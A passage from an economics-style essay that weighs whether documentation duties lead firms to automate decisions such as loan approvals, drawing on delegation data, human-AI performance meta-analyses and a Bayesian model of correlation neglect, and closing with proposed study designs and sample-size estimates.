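
Anthropic's June report gives no overall split between automation and collaboration, but it shows how much the design of a product affects delegation. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks that Claude carries out itself, scored 0.37 points higher than ordinary chat and Cowork, a similar product for office work. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more on the same kinds of task. For example, people producing a blog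 post typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but typically wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. A firm could therefore move from collaboration toward automation by buying a different product, without considering its records.

### Waiting for people

Speed gives firms another reason to remove people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, employees built tools to monitor the agents.

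*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Halving the other delays would therefore cut the total by only 10%, compared with 80% for removing the waits for people. As AI gets faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the time, so a firm gains more by dropping approvals.

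Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which Anthropic builds and sells. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. This is consistent with firms changing who does the work because of what AI can do, though companies that buy Claude are probably keener on AI than most.

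### Whether people improve on the machine

Firms may also automate because involving a person makes the results worse. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined experiments in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

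People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, based on 1,955 results from 420 papers. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone.

A firm considering full automation needs a different comparison, between the human-AI combination and whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the results allowed this comparison, and in those the combination did worse by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. On average, then, the experiments showed no human-AI synergy, which is when a person and an AI together beat the better of the two. Vaccaro and her co-authors found a similar result in 2024, a gap of 0.23 standard deviations, with mostly older kinds of AI and an almost entirely different set of studies.

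This doesn't mean firms should always automate, because people outperformed the AI in some experiments. The AI did clearly better on tasks that involved making a decision, but the two did about equally well on tasks that involved creating something. The performance argument for removing people is therefore strongest for decisions, which are also what documentation duties mostly cover.

In the worked loan example, the bank's choice depends heavily on how many of automation's 20 errors would remain if a loan officer worked with the machine. If 15 or more would remain, collaboration doesn't pay for itself, and the bank automates even without a documentation duty. The bank keeps the loan officer despite the duty if 10 or fewer would remain. The duty changes the bank's choice only at 12, 13 or 14 errors (at 11, it makes the costs of the two options equal). If people rarely improve on the machine,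 as the experiments suggest, most firms that automate would have done so without the duty.

Collaboration did better where people and AI divided the work. Dividing work also makes it easier to record who did what, as in the protocol for accountants. If a documentation duty led a bank to separate the officer's part from the system's, it might therefore improve the decisions as well as the records. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe the result on divided work as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

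The main result has limits too:

- The comparison with the better performer rests on 54 experiments. Without the eight outliers, the gap shrinks to 0.20 standard deviations.
- Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.
- Vaccaro and colleagues left out simple predictive models, so the results don't cover a conventional credit score.
- They included only peer-reviewed papers. Review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used AI that was weaker than what firms can buy now.
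- AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers' own checks covered 30 papers at each stage.

The experiments also measured task performance, not the cost of the work or who was liable for mistakes. A firm might keep a person involved even if that slightly lowers accuracy, because customers prefer it or the law requires it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An experiment with radiologists helps explain why a skilled person with a good AI can do worse than expected. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions didn't do so consistently and sometimes made diagnoses worse. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated them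 as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, but not both.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of the second mistake, known as correlation neglect. In the model, AI advice gives a person new information but also leads them to double-count information they share with the AI. The advice does harm when the effect of the double-counting is larger than the effect of the new information.

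In a simplified example, a loan officer estimates the plumber's income next year from 15 equally reliable clues, such as past accounts and current orders. The officer already knows two-thirds of the AI's clues. An officer who treats the AI's estimate as independent gives double weight to every clue they share. The table shows the average squared error of each method, with the officer's own error set at 100.

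| Clues the AI has | Clues it shares with the officer | AI alone | Officer who double-counts | Officer who combines correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 500 | 102 | 94 |
| 15 | 10 | 100 | 83 | 75 |
| 21 | 14 | 71 | 74 | 68 |

With a weak AI, the officer does slightly better by ignoring it, because double-counting adds about eight points of error and the AI's one new clue would remove only about six. With an AI that has as much information as the officer, the two together do better than either alone, even with the double-counting. With the strongest AI, the bank gets the best result by removing the officer, although the officer still has some information the AI lacks.

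Amin and colleagues find three patterns, depending on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI's advice helps, and automation becomes best only once the AI is strong enough. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI's advice does harm, a better AI's advice helps, and a very good AI should work alone, as in the table. When the overlap is large, advice never helps enough to be worthwhile, so as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

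In all three cases the AI eventually does best by itself, assuming people don't get better at using AI as it improves. If they do, the threshold for automation rises. In the last row of the table, an officer who combined the evidence correctly would beat the AI. To combine it correctly, the officer would need to know which clues the AI had used. A documentation duty could require the provider to supply that information, so in this case better records would favour collaboration.

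The model also covers cases in which people and AI are much more useful together than apart. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a doctor will treat only if the chance of disease is above 20%. The AI's reading of the lab results multiplies the odds of disease by 20, and so does the doctor's examination. Either one alone raises the chance to only about 2%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise it to about 29%, so the patient gets treated. Without the doctor, the patient would go untreated, however well the AI interpreted the lab results.

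Results also depend on how well the worker checks AI output. In the illustrative settings of Huang and colleagues' delegation model, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. By their formulas, a worker who is slightly too slow at the task and poor at finding errors delegates without checking, so the success rate falls to 65%. An equally slow worker who is good at finding errors delegates and checks, which raises the success rate to about 81%.

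An employer with the first kind of worker is paying someone to pass on the AI's answers, so it could automate, get the same results and save the wages. An employer with the second kind would lose a lot by automating. Two firms with the same AI, task and record-keeping duties could therefore make opposite choices.

### Why these figures can't isolate documentation

A survey that compares regulated and unregulated work can't isolate the effect of documentation, because the two differ in other ways. Lawmakers usually require records where mistakes do serious harm. Firms are more careful with such work for their own reasons, and the law sometimes requires a person to make the decision.

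These differences can reverse the apparent effect. Suppose a documentation duty raises the share of tasks that firms fully automate by five percentage points, from 40% to 45% for low-stakes tasks and from 5% to 10% for high-stakes ones. If 90% of unregulated tasks are low-stakes and 90% of regulated tasks are high-stakes, firms fully automate 36.5% of unregulated tasks and 13.5% of regulated ones. A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the duty reduces full automation by 23 points.

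The low figures from British finance therefore don't refute the claim, because autonomy might have been even rarer without documentation duties. A high rate of automation in a well-documented industry wouldn't prove it either, since firms there might automate because the AI is more accurate or cheaper. Carmakers had technical and commercial reasons for dropping Level 3 systems, whether or not the rules on recording handovers also influenced them.

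Automation can also cause legislators to require records, for example when complaints about automatic refusals lead to a new law. Automation and documentation would then rise together even if the records had no influence on firms' choices.

### A study that could

A convincing study would follow the same task across similar firms, only some of which face a new documentation duty. For example, Colorado's new AI law applies from 1 January 2027, so researchers could compare how lenders there and in nearby states decide on loans before and after that date.

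Suppose the share of lenders that fully automate small-loan decisions rises from 20% to 32% in Colorado and from 20% to 28% in the other states. Because better AI is available everywhere, the eight-point rise elsewhere is an estimate of what would have happened in Colorado without the law. The law then accounts for the remaining four points of Colorado's rise. This reasoning works only if lenders in both places would have automated at the same pace without the law.

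Colorado's law has drawbacks as a test. It also gives people a right to ask for human review, so researchers couldn't be sure that record-keeping caused the change. Lenders may have reorganised before the law took effect, which would make 2026 a poor baseline. If a national lender used one process everywhere, its branches in other states would change too, and the law's effect would look smaller than it was.

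Exemption thresholds are another possibility. If a duty applies only to lenders above a certain size, those just above and just below the line should be similar in most other respects. But several rules often start at the same size. In American banking, for example, both supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and limits on debit card fees start at $10 billion. Some lenders may also stay small to avoid the duty.

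A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. A supervisor could assign willing lenders to four groups by lottery:

1. Lenders in the first group keep their existing records.
2. Those in the second also log the AI system's version, inputs and outputs.
3. Those in the third also record what the loan officer contributed and why.
4. Those in the fourth have the same duties as the third but get free software that makes the officer's part easy to record.

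The second and third groups differ only in the extra work of documenting a person's part, so comparing them would test the core of the claim. If collaboration fell in the third group but not in the fourth, that extra work would be the likely reason. If it fell equally in both, loan officers might be avoiding disagreement because the records expose them to blame.

The competing explanations predict different results for the third group compared with the second.

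| Explanation | Full automation | Nominal review | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work costs too much to document | Rises | Little change | Falls |
| A signature protects the firm | Little change | Rises | Falls |
| Firms automate for speed or accuracy | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Records make people's work easier to manage | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Researchers would have to observe which arrangement each lender used, because a lender's written policy may call any sign-off a review. They could plant errors in officers' files and measure how often officers caught them. They would also need to do this in the first two groups, where lenders don't record what officers contribute, without adding so much monitoring that those groups became like the third.

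The trial would need many lenders, because each lender makes one choice about how to organise the work, however many loans it handles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in full automation from 20% of lenders to 30%, researchers would need about 290 lenders in each group. If full automation were as rare as broad autonomy is among British firms' agents, they would need more than 1,100 lenders in each group to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. The British survey had 105 detailed responses, far too few to detect an effect like that even if its questions had been designed to measure it.

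The last link in the claim, that oversight gets worse, could be tested by counting errors. Independent experts could decide a random sample of applications again, without knowing which arrangement produced the original decisions. Distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 1.2%, as in the worked example, would take about 3,900 decisions under each arrangement, and more if errors clustered within lenders. The experts should count the errors that remain after appeals and corrections, because a lender that stops reviewing every file may reassign its loan officers to handle appeals and corrections.
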